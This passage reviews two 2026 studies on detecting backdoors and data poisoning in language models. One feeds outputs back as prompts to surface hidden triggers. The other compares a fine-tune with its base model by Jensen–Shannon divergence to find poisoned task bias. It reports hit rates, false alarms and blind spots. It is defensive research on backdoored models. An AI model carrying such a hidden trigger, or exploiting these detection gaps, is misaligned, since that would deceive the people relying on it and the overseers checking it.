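Querying alone is still a weak way to find backdoors, even with a better method than asking harmful questions. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next prompt, to try to make the model produce its own trigger. Across six backdoored models, the loop found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 iterations (2.2%), and at least once in five of the models. Repeating the same prompt found triggers in only one model. The loop found one trigger in 190 iterations on the backdoored Llama model and reported two false triggers in 193 iterations on the clean base model.

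A tester with both models and a good idea of what to examine can do better. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for models that poisoned training has made biased on one task, such as summarising or answering questions about a particular subject. For each task on a prepared list, it compares the next-token probabilities P of the fine-tune and Q of the base using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

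which is 0 when the two models agree and larger the more they differ. It then compares sampled answers on the tasks that changed most and picks out words that are unusually common in the fine-tune's answers.

This method raised a false alarm on every repetition for one model in a set of 30 clean ones and one in a set of 48. In both cases, legitimate training on a task had introduced the suspicious words, so the method also has trouble telling a harmful change from a harmless one. It failed to identify most of the poisoned models when the poisoned task was missing from the list.
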